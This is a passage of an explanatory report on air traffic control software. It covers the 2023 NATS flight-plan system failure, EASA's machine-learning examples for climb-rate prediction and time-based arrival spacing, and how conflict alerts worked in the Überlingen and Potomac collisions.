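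The failure required two waypoints with the same code on either side of the UK, the second close to the flight's exit point from UK airspace. The airline's plan also had to include the first waypoint but neither the second nor the exit point. More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another, but this combination had not occurred in the over 15 million plans FPRSA-R had processed since 2018.

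NATS argues in its final report that the combination would have been extremely difficult to predict. That is probably true of the exact combination, but NATS had foreseen the underlying problem of duplicate names, and its design document explained how to handle them. The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, missed that logic while writing the code, which had turned out more complex than the company expected, and neither company found the omission in testing.

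### Nearly six hours to a repair

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems stop |
| 08:59 | Engineers on site try restarting the software |
| 11:00 | NATS limits UK traffic to 360 flights an hour |
| 11:47 | The on-call specialist arrives |
| 12:30 | The limit falls to 60 flights an hour |
| 12:39 | NATS calls the manufacturer |
| 13:00 | The limit falls to 30 flights an hour |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
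| 18:03 | The last restrictions end |

Restarting FPRSA-R could not fix the problem because the system that delivered its messages kept each one until FPRSA-R confirmed that it had processed it. FPRSA-R never confirmed the Paris plan, so the delivery system sent the plan again after each restart, and FPRSA-R stopped again. The engineers had set the delivery system to hold back new messages and believed that no data was getting through, so they ruled out a single bad plan as the cause and searched for a more complicated fault.

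Frequentis Comsoft had built both systems and knew how they worked together. Within nineteen minutes of NATS's call, it had told the operator how to isolate the message, although nobody yet knew what was wrong with it. Testing took up much of the next hour and a half. A specialist also lost time because the first server that engineers had restarted had no password database and could not verify his password, which was correct.

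NATS had followed its procedures, which took engineers through four levels of support one at a time. The specialist spent an hour and a half driving to the site, and nobody contacted the next level of support until he arrived. If someone had called the manufacturer at 09:06, when the specialist first joined remotely, and the later steps had taken the same time, automatic processing would have resumed at about 10:55, just before the restrictions began. This estimate is somewhat optimistic, since the manufacturer said the engineers' earlier work had helped it eliminate possible causes.

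### From 800 plans an hour to 60

FPRSA-R typically handles 800 plans an hour in a busy period. NATS could process about 60 an hour by hand using its seven terminals for typing in plans, so each plan took one person roughly seven minutes. The plans all came out of a single printer, in a format that staff had to translate before typing them in. NATS had more terminals at its Scottish centre, but the staff there had trained only to make small changes.

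The controllers' computer always holds the next four hours of flight data, so they did not lose it immediately. But the stored data goes out of date as flights leave late or change route. Staff spent their time correcting the data for aircraft already in the air, and flights still on the ground had to wait. NATS estimates that it would have needed restrictions after about two hours, however much data the computer had stored.

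A larger team could have kept more flights moving. According to NATS, replacing 80% of the automatic capacity would take about 200 extra people for the seven busiest months of the year and cost £10.75 million annually, and the extra typing would introduce more errors. The panel accepted that this was not worthwhile. But it put the total cost of the failure at £75 million to £100 million, so on cost alone the extra staff would pay for themselves if they prevented one such failure every seven to nine years. Little of that cost fell on NATS, which expected a penalty of about £1.8 million.

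### Safe in the air, costly on the ground

The shutdown did protect separation. Radar and radio still worked, and controllers had usable data on the aircraft already in their sectors. NATS and Eurocontrol then limited departures to a rate at which staff could keep the data accurate. NATS checked its radar recordings, safety reports and alerts for the day and found no safety events caused by the failure.

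Continuing with a wrong route could have been worse than stopping. Controllers rely on the planned route to know where an aircraft is going next, and some of their tools use it to predict conflicts. A wrong route could therefore have misled a controller and also kept the software from catching the controller's mistake.

The failure led airlines to cancel the flights of about 300,000 passengers. Another 95,000 were delayed by more than three hours, and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. Some passengers had packed their medication in suitcases they could no longer reach. The last passengers did not complete their journeys until the following weekend. NATS acknowledges that restricting flights moves risk from the air to the ground, where other organisations have to deal with it.

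The extent of the shutdown is much harder to defend. A problem with one flight plan, which one person could have typed in by hand, led the program to stop processing all plans. NATS told the panel that the program could not set the plan aside because the error had prevented it from completing the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue. NATS also said the program could not determine whether one plan was bad or many. The manufacturer added that plans must not go missing, because later messages update earlier ones.

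The panel was not persuaded, and further tests by NATS in June 2024 supported the panel's view. The original 2018 version of FPRSA-R contained a separate check that would have flagged the route as nonsensical, sent the plan to a person and continued processing the other plans. NATS had not known the check was there. The manufacturer removed it in 2021 while rewriting the software for a change to the airspace run from Prestwick. Until then, for almost three years, the software would have handled this plan safely without stopping.

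The argument about many bad plans still has some merit, since a corrupted database could damage every route at once. But designers could handle both a single bad plan and many by having the system set aside any plan that fails, along with later updates to it, and stop completely only if several plans fail within a few minutes.

The CAA had not audited the 2018 software or the 2021 rewrite because it judged that neither was likely to introduce significant safety risks. It was right about safety, but a regulator that chooses what to inspect only by the danger to aircraft will tend to overlook systems whose failure strands passengers. The panel recommended giving lost capacity more weight when deciding what to audit.

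### Why the backup did not help

The two FPRSA-R systems were in different rooms and had separate power supplies and data feeds, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. When one cause disables several supposedly independent systems, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

The chance of losing both systems is the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has. Suppose hardware faults put each machine out of action for one hour in 1,000. If the faults are independent, both are down for one hour in a million, so the backup makes a total loss 1,000 times rarer. But a bad flight plan that stops the first machine is certain to stop the second. If such a plan arrives once in five years, both machines stop once in five years, and a third or fourth copy would stop too.

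NATS and Frequentis Comsoft said the backup was mainly meant for hardware and connection failures and was well designed for them. Protecting against software errors requires the main and backup systems to differ in some way. NATS uses different software in its main and backup systems for radio and radar, but neither company knew of an air traffic provider that did this for flight plans. The main reason is that developing and checking a second program is expensive. A second team might also make the same mistake, particularly in code that is hard to write.

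A simpler remedy would have been to prevent the backup system from receiving any message that had stopped the primary. The backup would then have continued processing every flight plan except the one for the Paris flight. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have worked this way.

### Lessons for software that learns

Learned planning software will also meet inputs that its developers never saw, and a long record of success is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. If a program handles 15 million plans without a failure, statisticians can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about once in 5 million plans. FPRSA-R was processing roughly 3 million a year, so its clean record was compatible with a failure about every 20 months. Even that limit holds only if future traffic resembles past traffic.

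The need for an independent fallback also applies to learned models. Two copies of a model will make identical errors, and two different models trained on the same recorded traffic may well share its gaps. A simple calculation from the filed route and speed would be a less accurate but more independent backup. Fixed rules can also check a model's output. The check that disappeared in 2021 would work equally well on a route from a learned model, since no flight can leave a country before entering it. Retraining a model, like rewriting a program, can change its output, so developers need to repeat old tests after every update.

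People also need to practise working without the software. NATS found that it had no plan covering an FPRSA-R failure from the first alarm to full recovery. A checklist for flow managers gave the expected outage as up to an hour. Controllers and senior managers took part in incident exercises, but NATS engineers did not. Users of a reliable system rarely have to work without it, so they need rehearsals more than users of an unreliable one.

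The British failure is a poor guide to how a learned model would fail. FPRSA-R stopped and set off an alarm at once, whereas a learned model normally gives an answer to any input it can read. It might have handled the Paris plan better, by assigning the route that such flights usually take. But it might also assign the usual route to a flight that was going another way, and nothing in the output would look wrong. In a planning tool such as SMART, such a mistake could go unnoticed until the extra aircraft arrived.

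Developers can try to make a learned model stop when it should by measuring how far each input lies from the training data and sending the most unusual ones to a person. Airlines had planned about 7,000 flights through UK airspace on the day of the failure. If the software had set aside 1% of them, staff would have had 70 to process, which would have taken a little over an hour at the manual rate. At 10%, they would have needed nearly 12 hours. This kind of filter will still miss errors on flights that look ordinary, so planners also need to compare forecasts with actual traffic through the day and set an alarm for when they diverge.

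A learned model would also be harder to repair, because engineers could not simply add a missing piece of logic as they did to FPRSA-R.

### Changes since the failure

NATS filtered out similar plans straight after the failure and installed a permanent fix for this one kind of error on the night of 18 September 2023. In July 2024 the CAA undertook to work with NATS on the wider problem of keeping FPRSA-R running when errors occurred that nobody had specified.

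The panel made 34 recommendations to NATS, the CAA, the government, airlines and airports. They included regular rehearsals across the industry and reviews of how NATS checks its suppliers' software, where it uses different software in its backups and when it has skilled engineers on site. The CAA (2025) reported that 18 were complete by the end of April 2025. The Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Aviation, Department for Transport* (2026) reported that 32 were complete in March 2026, with two still waiting for evidence from NATS. In June 2026, the CAA's *Addendum* (2026) reported that all 34 were either complete or fully part of continuing policy and practice.

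That wording also covers unfinished work. Some recommendations were for the government to change the law, for example to let the CAA penalise airlines without going to court. The Department for Transport (2025) promised to legislate when parliamentary time allowed, and in March 2026 the minister was still looking for opportunities to do so.

NATS is due to replace FPRSA-R in 2030, 15 years later than it once planned. The panel warned that the staff who know the old system well enough to maintain it will have retired by then.

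## Machine learning in trajectory prediction and landing intervals

FPRSA-R only had to convert a route from one format to another, but other programs have to predict when an aircraft will reach each point on its route, and at what level. Sector counts and conflict warnings are based on that prediction. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 works through two air traffic examples in which machine learning supplies part of the prediction. In one, a model predicts how fast aircraft climb and descend. In the other, several models predict how long an aircraft will take to fly the last few miles to the runway, so that controllers can space arrivals by time instead of distance.

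EASA took comments on the draft third edition until 12 August 2026. The draft widens the paper's scope, but the additions don't affect either example because both use supervised learning at Level 1.

### Why climb rates are hard to predict

An aircraft climbs with whatever thrust is left after overcoming drag. At a steady speed:

climb rate = speed × (thrust − drag) ÷ weight

Two jets that appear as the same aircraft type on a controller's screen can climb at different rates because their weights differ. For example, a medium-sized jet might fly at 200 metres a second (about 390 knots) on 80 kilonewtons of thrust. At 60 tonnes, its drag might be 35 kilonewtons, and it climbs at about 3,000 feet a minute. At 75 tonnes, its wings must produce more lift, which raises the drag to perhaps 43 kilonewtons, and it climbs at about 2,000 feet a minute.

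The crew's choice of speed also affects the climb. A jet that climbs at a higher airspeed covers ground faster but usually gains height more slowly. While it accelerates, some of the spare thrust goes into speed instead of height. Many aircraft accelerate at around 10,000 feet, where a common speed limit ends. Crews often climb on less than full power to reduce engine wear.

The airline knows an aircraft's weight and planned speeds before departure, but a traditional flight plan omits the weight and climb speed. Ground computers therefore use standard values for each aircraft type. Eurocontrol keeps its values in BADA, the Base of Aircraft Data.

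One alternative to machine learning is to ask airlines for the missing data. Eurocontrol's extended flight plan includes take-off mass, which control centres can show to controllers. It also includes a performance profile and a speed schedule, which ground computers use to calculate trajectories, according to Eurocontrol. A model would still be useful for flights whose airlines send only the old flight plan, and for other flights it could use the take-off mass as an input.

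### How 500 feet a minute becomes 2,500 feet

Suppose a departing jet is passing 13,500 feet and in five minutes will cross the path of another jet cruising at 24,000 feet. A program predicts a climb of 2,500 feet a minute, which would put the departing jet at 26,000 feet by then, 2,000 feet above the other. If the jet climbs at 2,000 feet a minute instead, it will be at 23,500 feet, 500 feet below the other. Over five minutes, the error of 500 feet a minute in climb rate becomes an altitude error of 2,500 feet, two and a half times the vertical separation minimum.

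A controller using the fail-safe method would stop the climb at 23,000 feet until the two aircraft had passed, and the error would waste only a little fuel. The error becomes dangerous if the controller clears the jet all the way up because the program predicts a comfortable gap. Even then it would grow gradually, and halfway through the five minutes radar would show the jet 1,250 feet lower than predicted, leaving the controller two and a half minutes to act.

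Conflict-detection software has to allow for errors in the predicted climb rate. If the rate may be wrong by 500 feet a minute, a climbing jet could be up to 2,500 feet above or below its predicted level after five minutes. With the 1,000-foot minimum separation added, the software must flag any crossing aircraft within 3,500 feet of that level, a band 7,000 feet deep. Halving the error reduces the band to 4,500 feet. If traffic is spread evenly across the levels, the controller would see 36% fewer possible conflicts, and nearly all those removed would have been false alarms.

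### Eurocontrol's climb-rate model

Eurocontrol's flow management computer recalculates a flight's trajectory whenever its route, departure time or position changes. EASA estimates that the computer calculates roughly 300 million trajectories, including simulations, on a normal day with 30,000 flights, or 10,000 per flight. In one example, a neural network replaces the part of the program that estimates climb and descent rates.

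The developers trained it on nearly all flights in the European network from January 2018 to September 2020. They divided each climb and descent into altitude bands and calculated how fast the aircraft passed through each one, which gave about 400 million samples. They smoothed radar noise and left out flights that climbed and descended several times. They also discarded 0.1% of the samples as physically unrealistic. EASA gives the cut-off as 1,000 feet a minute, which must be a mistake, because airliners routinely climb at twice that rate and the limit would have removed far more than 0.1%.

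The final network has ten inputs:

- the aircraft type, individual registration and airline;
- the day of the year;
- the latitude and longitude of the departure and destination airports;
- the altitude band, and the climb rate from the existing calculation.

The network's ten inputs omit weight and planned climb speed, but it can partly infer them. A flight from Madrid to Helsinki carries more fuel than one from Madrid to Lisbon, and the airline and season are clues to how full it is. But if the same aircraft flies the same route twice in a day, once full and once half empty, the inputs hardly distinguish the two flights. The developers also prepared wind data, but the final inputs include no weather data.

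The researchers measured each input's importance by shuffling its values and checking how much worse the predictions became. The altitude band mattered most. Aircraft type mattered about ten times as much in the climb as in the descent, probably because engines and weight limit a climb, while controllers and local procedures largely determine how an aircraft descends.

The evidence of accuracy is encouraging but limited. EASA's charts show the network's predictions scattered less widely around the actual climb rates than BADA's, but the text gives no average error in feet a minute. The developers also replayed three days of traffic from 2020 with the old and new calculations. The new calculation improved an average network measure by 6.1% on 10 August, 5.5% on 14 February and 4.6% on 18 December, though EASA does not state the measure's unit. The training records ended on 30 September, so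 only the December day fell outside the training period, and it showed the smallest gain. That day comes closest to real use, but a single day's result could easily differ by chance.

The test set, 5% of the samples chosen at random, raises a similar doubt. If the developers drew individual samples instead of whole flights, the training data included other altitude bands from the same climbs. Because its inputs included the registration, the date and both airports, the network could have done well partly by matching test samples to flights in the training data. A test on data from a later year would be much more convincing.

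### What happens if the climb rate is wrong

Flow managers, airline dispatchers and controllers receive the predicted trajectories. For a flow manager, an error in the predicted climb rate is likely to do little harm. Suppose a jet at 10,000 feet is climbing towards a sector that starts at 24,500. At the predicted 2,500 feet a minute, it would get there in just under six minutes, but if it climbs at 2,000, it takes a little over seven. It enters the sector about a minute and a half late and 10 miles further along its route, which rarely matters in an hourly count.

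EASA classifies the model as Level 1A because it makes a trajectory more precise without suggesting an action. The software must meet assurance level 4, the least strict.

EASA also argues that people or machines make any decision based on the trajectory "with many indirections". Each extra step is another chance to catch an error, but it also means the final user knows less about where the number came from. Level 4 evidence would be too weak for a program such as ARGOS, the Eurocontrol prototype that uses learned climb rates in automating controllers' decisions.

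In *Use of AI in Climb and Descent Calculation*, the safety case on which the example draws, Krastev (2021) described the model as still in exploratory development. The requirements in the example state that the surrounding program must check each prediction against set criteria, raise an alarm if a prediction takes too long, and be able to calculate the rate another way, for example with the old calculation from BADA. A range check would catch a predicted climb of 9,000 feet a minute, but it would miss a prediction of 2,500 when the correct rate was 2,000.

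Two of the safety assumptions in EASA's account look too optimistic. It assumes that the network cannot make wrong predictions for several flights in a row, because testing would have exposed this. But errors in learned models tend to come in groups. If an airline starts flying fuller aircraft, for example, the network may overestimate the climb of every one of them. EASA's account also assumes that the old calculation cannot fail for all flights, because it has worked for years, but FPRSA-R had also worked for years before it failed. The fallback also shares memory and processors with the network, so a shortage could disable both. The developers had not yet tested how the network would respond to an unknown airport or aircraft type.

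### Spacing arrivals by time

Every aircraft leaves wake turbulence, two spinning columns of air behind its wings that can roll an aircraft following too closely. Controllers therefore keep arrivals a minimum distance apart, based on the size of both aircraft.

Suppose the minimum separation for a pair of aircraft is 5 miles and the follower approaches at an airspeed of 150 knots. In calm conditions, it covers those 5 miles in 120 seconds. In a 30-knot headwind, its ground speed falls to 120 knots and the same distance takes 150 seconds. If every pair were like this one, the runway would handle 24 landings an hour instead of 30. Time-based separation keeps the interval at 120 seconds by reducing the distance to 4 miles.

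| Headwind | Speed over the ground | Time to fly 5 miles | Landings an hour at 5 miles | Distance flown in 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 knots | 120 seconds | 30 | 5 miles |
| 15 knots | 135 knots | 133 seconds | 27 | 4.5 miles |
| 30 knots | 120 knots | 150 seconds | 24 | 4 miles |
| 45 knots | 105 knots | 171 seconds | 21 | 3.5 miles |

The spacings in the last column give 30 landings an hour in any of these winds. EASA notes that lost landings are most disruptive when they delay the first flights of the day, because the delay carries over to all of those aircraft's later flights.

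The obvious concern is that the aircraft are closer together, which gives the wake less time to decay. The wake drifts with the wind, so although the interval over the ground is the same, a follower 4 miles behind and flying through the air at 150 knots reaches the leader's wake after 96 seconds instead of 120. But wakes usually break up sooner in a strong wind, and a headwind carries them back to where the approach path is higher, so the follower tends to pass above them. The safety case has to show that these effects make up for the wake having 24 seconds less to decay. EASA's criterion is that the chance of a wake encounter of a given severity must be no higher than for the same pair at the old distance in reasonable worst-case conditions.

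Controllers cannot work out a new distance for every pair of aircraft and every change of wind, so a tool draws two marks on the screen behind each arriving aircraft. The final target distance shows how far back the next aircraft must be when the leader reaches the runway. The initial target distance is larger, because the gap closes when the leader slows down. Suppose the leader slows from 160 to 130 knots over the ground when it is 4 miles out. It takes 111 seconds to reach the runway, and a follower still doing 160 knots covers 4.9 miles in that time. The follower must therefore start 4.9 miles behind the leader if it is to be 4 miles behind when the leader reaches the runway. Engineers call using this extra mark optimised runway delivery.

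### Where the learning enters

The learned models in the example come from COAST, a Eurocontrol service that trains them on radar tracks, flight data and weather records. One model predicts how long the following aircraft will take to reach the runway from each point on the approach. Others estimate how far off that prediction could be, and the tool uses those estimates to set a buffer that it adds to the distance.

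The tool then applies fixed rules to the result. Suppose the models give a wake distance of 4.2 miles, the radar minimum is 3 miles, and the leading aircraft needs a 3.5-mile gap to leave the runway in time. The tool shows the largest of these, 4.2 miles. If the models had given a wake distance of 5.3 miles, the tool would have reduced it to the ordinary 5-mile minimum.

For wake turbulence, the learned models can shorten the old separation distance but never lengthen it. When an aircraft in a tailwind flies 5 miles in less than 120 seconds, controllers therefore get the same short interval as before. This fits EASA's description of the aim as being "as safe as before" rather than safer.

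The buffer is the main margin against wake turbulence. Developers set it from how much the interval between arrivals varied at the old distance in light winds. If, for one aircraft type, half the intervals were shorter than 120 seconds, 10% were shorter than 112 and 1% were shorter than 106, the tool must choose a distance in any wind at which no more than the same shares of pairs fall below those times.

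If prediction errors follow a bell curve, the average interval the tool must aim for depends on their usual size (the standard deviation):

| Usual size of the error | To meet the 50% limit | To meet the 10% limit | To meet the 1% limit | Interval the tool must aim for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 120 | 117 | 115 | 120 seconds |
| 8 seconds | 120 | 122 | 125 | 125 seconds |

The more accurate model restores all 30 landings an hour, while the less accurate one allows about one fewer because the 1% limit adds five seconds to each interval. As in flow management, better predictions reduce the margin needed for the same risk, provided the developers estimate the errors accurately. If they believe the usual error is 4 seconds when it is 8, the tool will aim for 120 seconds and about 4% of pairs will fall below 106 seconds, four times the permitted share.

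### Limits on when the tool may use the models

An airport will never have enough data on every combination of aircraft, airline, runway and wind. The landing-interval tool handles this better than the climb-rate example. Its developers test the models on data they were not trained on, and check whether the error rates are within the limits for separate groups of flights, such as one aircraft type or one airline. The tool uses the learned models only for groups that pass. For other flights, it calculates the distance between aircraft with a more cautious model that doesn't use machine learning.

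Passing requires about 300 landings without a single short interval, enough for developers to be 95% confident that no more than 1% of intervals are too short. An aircraft type that lands twice a week would take almost three years to provide them. EASA allows a small tolerance above the limits, which shortens the wait somewhat, but rare types will stay on the cautious model for a long time. Because this fallback is in everyday use, engineers find out whether it works without waiting for an emergency.

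Developers must also compare the learned distances with those from a physics-based model and investigate the largest differences. The March 2024 text still had only a placeholder for how closely the two must agree.

If the displayed distance is too short, the following aircraft could meet a strong wake, land before the leader has left the runway, or come too close to the leader in the air. Tower and approach controllers act on the marks within a minute or two, so there is much less time to catch an error than in flow management. EASA envisages assurance level 3, one step stricter than for the climb rates, but the airport's air traffic control provider would have to confirm this with the local authority. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft third edition, describes a proposal to relax the required level by one step for AI that makes operations safer overall.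 A tool intended only to keep operations as safe as before would have difficulty qualifying.

### Gains at airports

Time-based separation does not depend on machine learning. London Heathrow has used it since 2015, and EASA notes that other airports have it too. There is much less evidence on what the learned models add. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Enhanced optimised runway delivery for arrivals (eORD) with machine learning* presents more accurate speed predictions as part of a tool in development. A related project predicts how long each aircraft will stay on the runway, so controllers can reduce the gap behind those that leave quickly. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Machine Learning Helps Raise Capacity for Arrivals* calls it a candidate solution that is "expected to increase runway throughput", which is a forecast, not an airport result. EASA's example shows which aircraft types and airlines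 meet the limits but gives no landing rates.

Comparing landing rates before and after installation would not show how much machine learning contributed, because an airport may change several things at once. EUROCONTROL's *RWY Throughput Enhancement Solutions* shows that the final target distance mark also works with ordinary distance minima. The mark alone could help controllers space aircraft more consistently, and switching from distance-based to time-based minima could recover more landings in a headwind. Only gains beyond these two effects would be due to machine learning.

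Since the tool already contains a cautious model, an airport could have it calculate both distances for every pair and record the difference before the learned models affect any aircraft. If the learned models reduced the distance by an average of 0.2 miles at a ground speed of 120 knots, they would save six seconds per arrival, enough for between one and two more landings an hour.

### A number that controllers can hardly check

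Controllers can stop a jet at a lower level if they distrust its predicted climb, or leave a wider gap if they distrust a mark on the approach screen. EASA therefore says that the controller keeps full authority over the arrivals. But authority to reject an action does not help much if the controller cannot tell that the number it is based on is wrong.

Under the old rules, approach controllers could memorize the wake distances and notice a wrong one. With time-based separation, the correct distance varies with the wind and the pair of aircraft, so controllers can't tell whether 4.2 miles should have been 4.5. EASA acknowledges this problem for the initial target distance and classifies that part of the tool as Level 1B because controllers are neither trained nor accustomed to setting that distance themselves. It classifies the final target distance as Level 1A, reasoning that controllers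 used to get a distance from a table and now get one from the tool. That comparison describes the procedure accurately but overlooks that controllers could memorize the table.

Leaving more space as a precaution is a poor substitute for checking. In the 30-knot headwind, an extra half-mile behind every aircraft adds 15 seconds to each interval and reduces the landing rate from 30 an hour to fewer than 27. This would lose more than half of the gain from time-based separation.

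Controllers have always relied on some numbers they cannot check, including the aircraft positions on their radar screens. This is reasonable if somebody else keeps checking, and in both of these examples the correct answer is available within minutes, because radar shows how fast the jet actually climbed and every landing shows how long the approach took. At an airport with 600 arrivals a day, all spaced exactly at the mark, the 1% limit would allow 42 very short intervals a week. If the true rate doubled, there would be about 84, far too many to put down to chance. For an aircraft type that lands twice a week, the same deterioration could go unnoticed for years. These checks depend on somebody keeping records, and the proposed design for calculating the final target distance doesn't include a recorder. EASA expects the company that builds the models into the controllers' equipment to add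 one.

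## Conflict alerts and the collisions at Überlingen and Washington

A conflict alert, like the distance marks on an approach screen, depends on a prediction that the controller has little time to check. Most alerts use fixed rules and simple geometry, not AI. Their record still helps in judging AI warnings, because controllers have used them for decades and investigators have reconstructed, to the second, how two collisions happened despite them.

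### How the software predicts a conflict

The software estimates each aircraft's speed and direction from its last few radar positions and assumes that it will continue in a straight line. Let r be the position of aircraft B relative to aircraft A, and v the velocity of B relative to A. After a time t, the relative position is r + vt. The aircraft are closest when the line between them is at right angles to v, because the distance has then stopped shrinking and has not yet begun to grow. In symbols, (r + vt)·v = 0, which gives

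t = −(r·v) ÷ |v|²

The dot product r·v is the product of the two eastward components plus the product of the two northward components, and |v|² is the square of the relative speed. A negative t means the aircraft are already moving apart.

For example, aircraft A is at (0, 0) and flying east. Aircraft B is at (16, −20), 16 nautical miles east and 20 nautical miles south of A, and flying north. Both are at the same level and fly at 8 nautical miles a minute, or 480 knots.

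- r = (16, −20)
- v = (0, 8) − (8, 0) = (−8, 8)
- r·v = 16 × (−8) + (−20) × 8 = −288
- |v|² = 64 + 64 = 128
- t = 288 ÷ 128 = 2.25 minutes

By then the relative position is (16 − 18, −20 + 18), or (−2, −2), so the aircraft are 2.8 miles apart. They first come within 5 miles after about 113 seconds. If the controller needs the 85 seconds estimated earlier to get one aircraft 1,000 feet below the other, that leaves 28 seconds.

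The software repeats the calculation for every pair of nearby aircraft each time the radar updates. It predicts their levels in a similar way, and sounds an alert only if they will be too close both horizontally and vertically.

### How a turn or a climb breaks the prediction

Aircraft do not always fly straight. If B turns 20 degrees left immediately, it passes behind A and misses it by 7.2 miles. If it turns a minute later, it still misses A by 5.2 miles. The controller may already have told B's pilot to make that turn at a waypoint a minute ahead. Software that has no record of the instruction will still sound a nuisance alert, which requires no further action from the controller.

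A turn can also leave too little time for a full warning. Two jets flying side by side at the same speed, 10 miles apart, have no relative velocity, so the software predicts no conflict. If one of them turns 45 degrees towards the other, they lose separation 59 seconds later. If the software needed two new positions to confirm the turn, a radar that updates every 12 seconds would take 24 of those seconds to provide them.

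Climbs cause the same problem. Suppose A and B follow the same tracks as before, but A is at 35,000 feet and B is climbing through 31,500 feet at 2,000 feet a minute. A straight-line prediction puts B less than 300 feet above A when they come within 5 miles of each other. But if the controller has cleared B only to 34,000 feet, it will level off after 75 seconds and pass 1,000 feet below A.

Designers can prevent this nuisance alert by giving the software the cleared level. The software then predicts that B will level off. If the pilot climbs past 34,000 feet by mistake, the software can react only afterwards, when at most 38 seconds remain before the aircraft lose separation. Predicting further ahead would give more warning of real conflicts, but it would also cause more alerts about aircraft that were going to turn or level off anyway.

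Machine learning could improve the prediction by estimating how fast B climbs or when it is likely to turn. But a model trained on ordinary traffic will learn that pilots nearly always level off where they should. This weakness matters more for alerts than for planning, because alerts are meant to catch the rare flight that does not level off. It would be safer to use the learned prediction to add or rank warnings than to use it to suppress any that the straight-line calculation produces.

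### Überlingen, July 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M was flying 60 passengers from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, in airspace that the Zurich control centre managed, and their paths crossed at right angles. They collided near the town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft.

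The German accident investigation bureau's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) describes two conflict alerts at the Zurich control centre. The visual alert was meant to appear 120 seconds before two aircraft came within 6.5 miles of each other at nearly the same level, and the audible alert sounded once they were that close. That night, technicians were changing the centre's sectors and had switched the controllers' screens to a fallback mode in which the visual alert did not work. The controller did not know this, and nothing on the screen indicated it.

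He was also alone, apart from an assistant who was not qualified to control traffic. A colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. An unexpected late flight to Friedrichshafen forced him to work at two adjacent positions, with two radio frequencies and two radar screens set to different scales. Technicians had disconnected the main telephone lines and the backup line had a fault, so he spent part of the last few minutes trying to phone Friedrichshafen.

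| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | A conflict alert goes off at the neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe |
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb |
| 21:35:00 | Zurich's audible alert sounds, but nobody notices it |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
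| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent, which the controller does not hear |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The missing visual alert probably mattered much more than the unheard audible one. The audible alert sounded only after the controller had told the Tupolev to descend. The aircraft were closing at about 12 miles a minute, so under Zurich's settings the visual alert would have appeared around 21:33:00, nearly two minutes before he acted. The BFU concluded that he could easily have resolved the conflict by himself if he had noticed it earlier.

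The Karlsruhe controller had a working alert and understood it, but could not act on it. He and his colleagues tried eleven times to telephone Zurich. They could in theory have called the aircraft on the emergency frequency, but the rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller first.

The Tupolev's crew had just begun to descend on the controller's instruction when TCAS issued a spoken instruction to climb. The copilot pointed this out, and the instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then said the other aircraft was ahead and to the right, when it was on the left. Meanwhile, the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended too.

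Either the controller's plan or the TCAS plan would probably have prevented the collision on its own. Eurocontrol simulations showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. If the Boeing had stayed level, as the controller planned, the Tupolev would have been about 1,100 feet below it when their paths crossed. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev descended on the controller's instruction while the Boeing descended on a TCAS instruction.

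TCAS could reverse its instructions during an encounter, but only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. They did not meet this condition because both were descending at similar rates. Engineers had already developed a change to the logic that, in Eurocontrol's simulation, would have produced a reversal. Both aircraft would have been saved if the Boeing's crew had followed that reversal, according to the simulation.

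BFU recommended that the Zurich controller's screen show when the conflict alert is unavailable, and that the audible warning be loud enough to hear and continue until someone acknowledges it. A failed alert looks the same as a working one that has detected no conflict, so without a status indication a controller will assume that silence means there is no conflict.

### Why pilots follow TCAS over the controller

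The rules in force in 2002 did not make clear which instruction the Tupolev's crew should follow. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets global aviation standards, warned against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS instruction, but the warning was in an annex of mainly technical specifications. Its operating procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, and the Tupolev's flight manual gave the controller's instructions priority.

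In January 2001, before the Überlingen collision, two wide-bodied aircraft nearly collided over Japan after one crew's TCAS instruction conflicted with the controller's. Passengers and crew were injured. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) recounts that the agency wrote to governments in August 2002 to stress that pilots must follow TCAS, and that it strengthened the operating procedures the next year. Pilots must now follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's, and must never manoeuvre the opposite way. The procedures make an exception when following TCAS would endanger the aircraft, and give priority to warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground.

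Controllers have a matching duty under the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*. A controller who hears that a pilot is following TCAS must not try to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". Until the aircraft is back under normal control, the controller is not responsible for separating it from any other aircraft that its manoeuvre affects.

TCAS instructions take priority over a controller's for practical reasons, not because computers generally make better decisions. TCAS recalculates the time to closest approach every second, whereas Zurich's radar picture updated every 12 seconds. It coordinates its instruction with the other aircraft's unit, while the controller may not know that either crew has received one. It also has a narrow task and orders only vertical manoeuvres, so extensive simulation and even formal proof are more practical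 than for a program that manages a whole sector.

The rule still depends on the pilot telling the controller what is happening. The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report because the copilot was out of his seat and the frequency was busy. The BFU recommended transmitting TCAS instructions to control centres automatically. Automated routing software would need this information even more than people do, since it could otherwise keep sending instructions that a crew was right to ignore.

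### Washington, January 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and American Airlines flight 5342 collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board both aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, describes the collision in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) as the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001.

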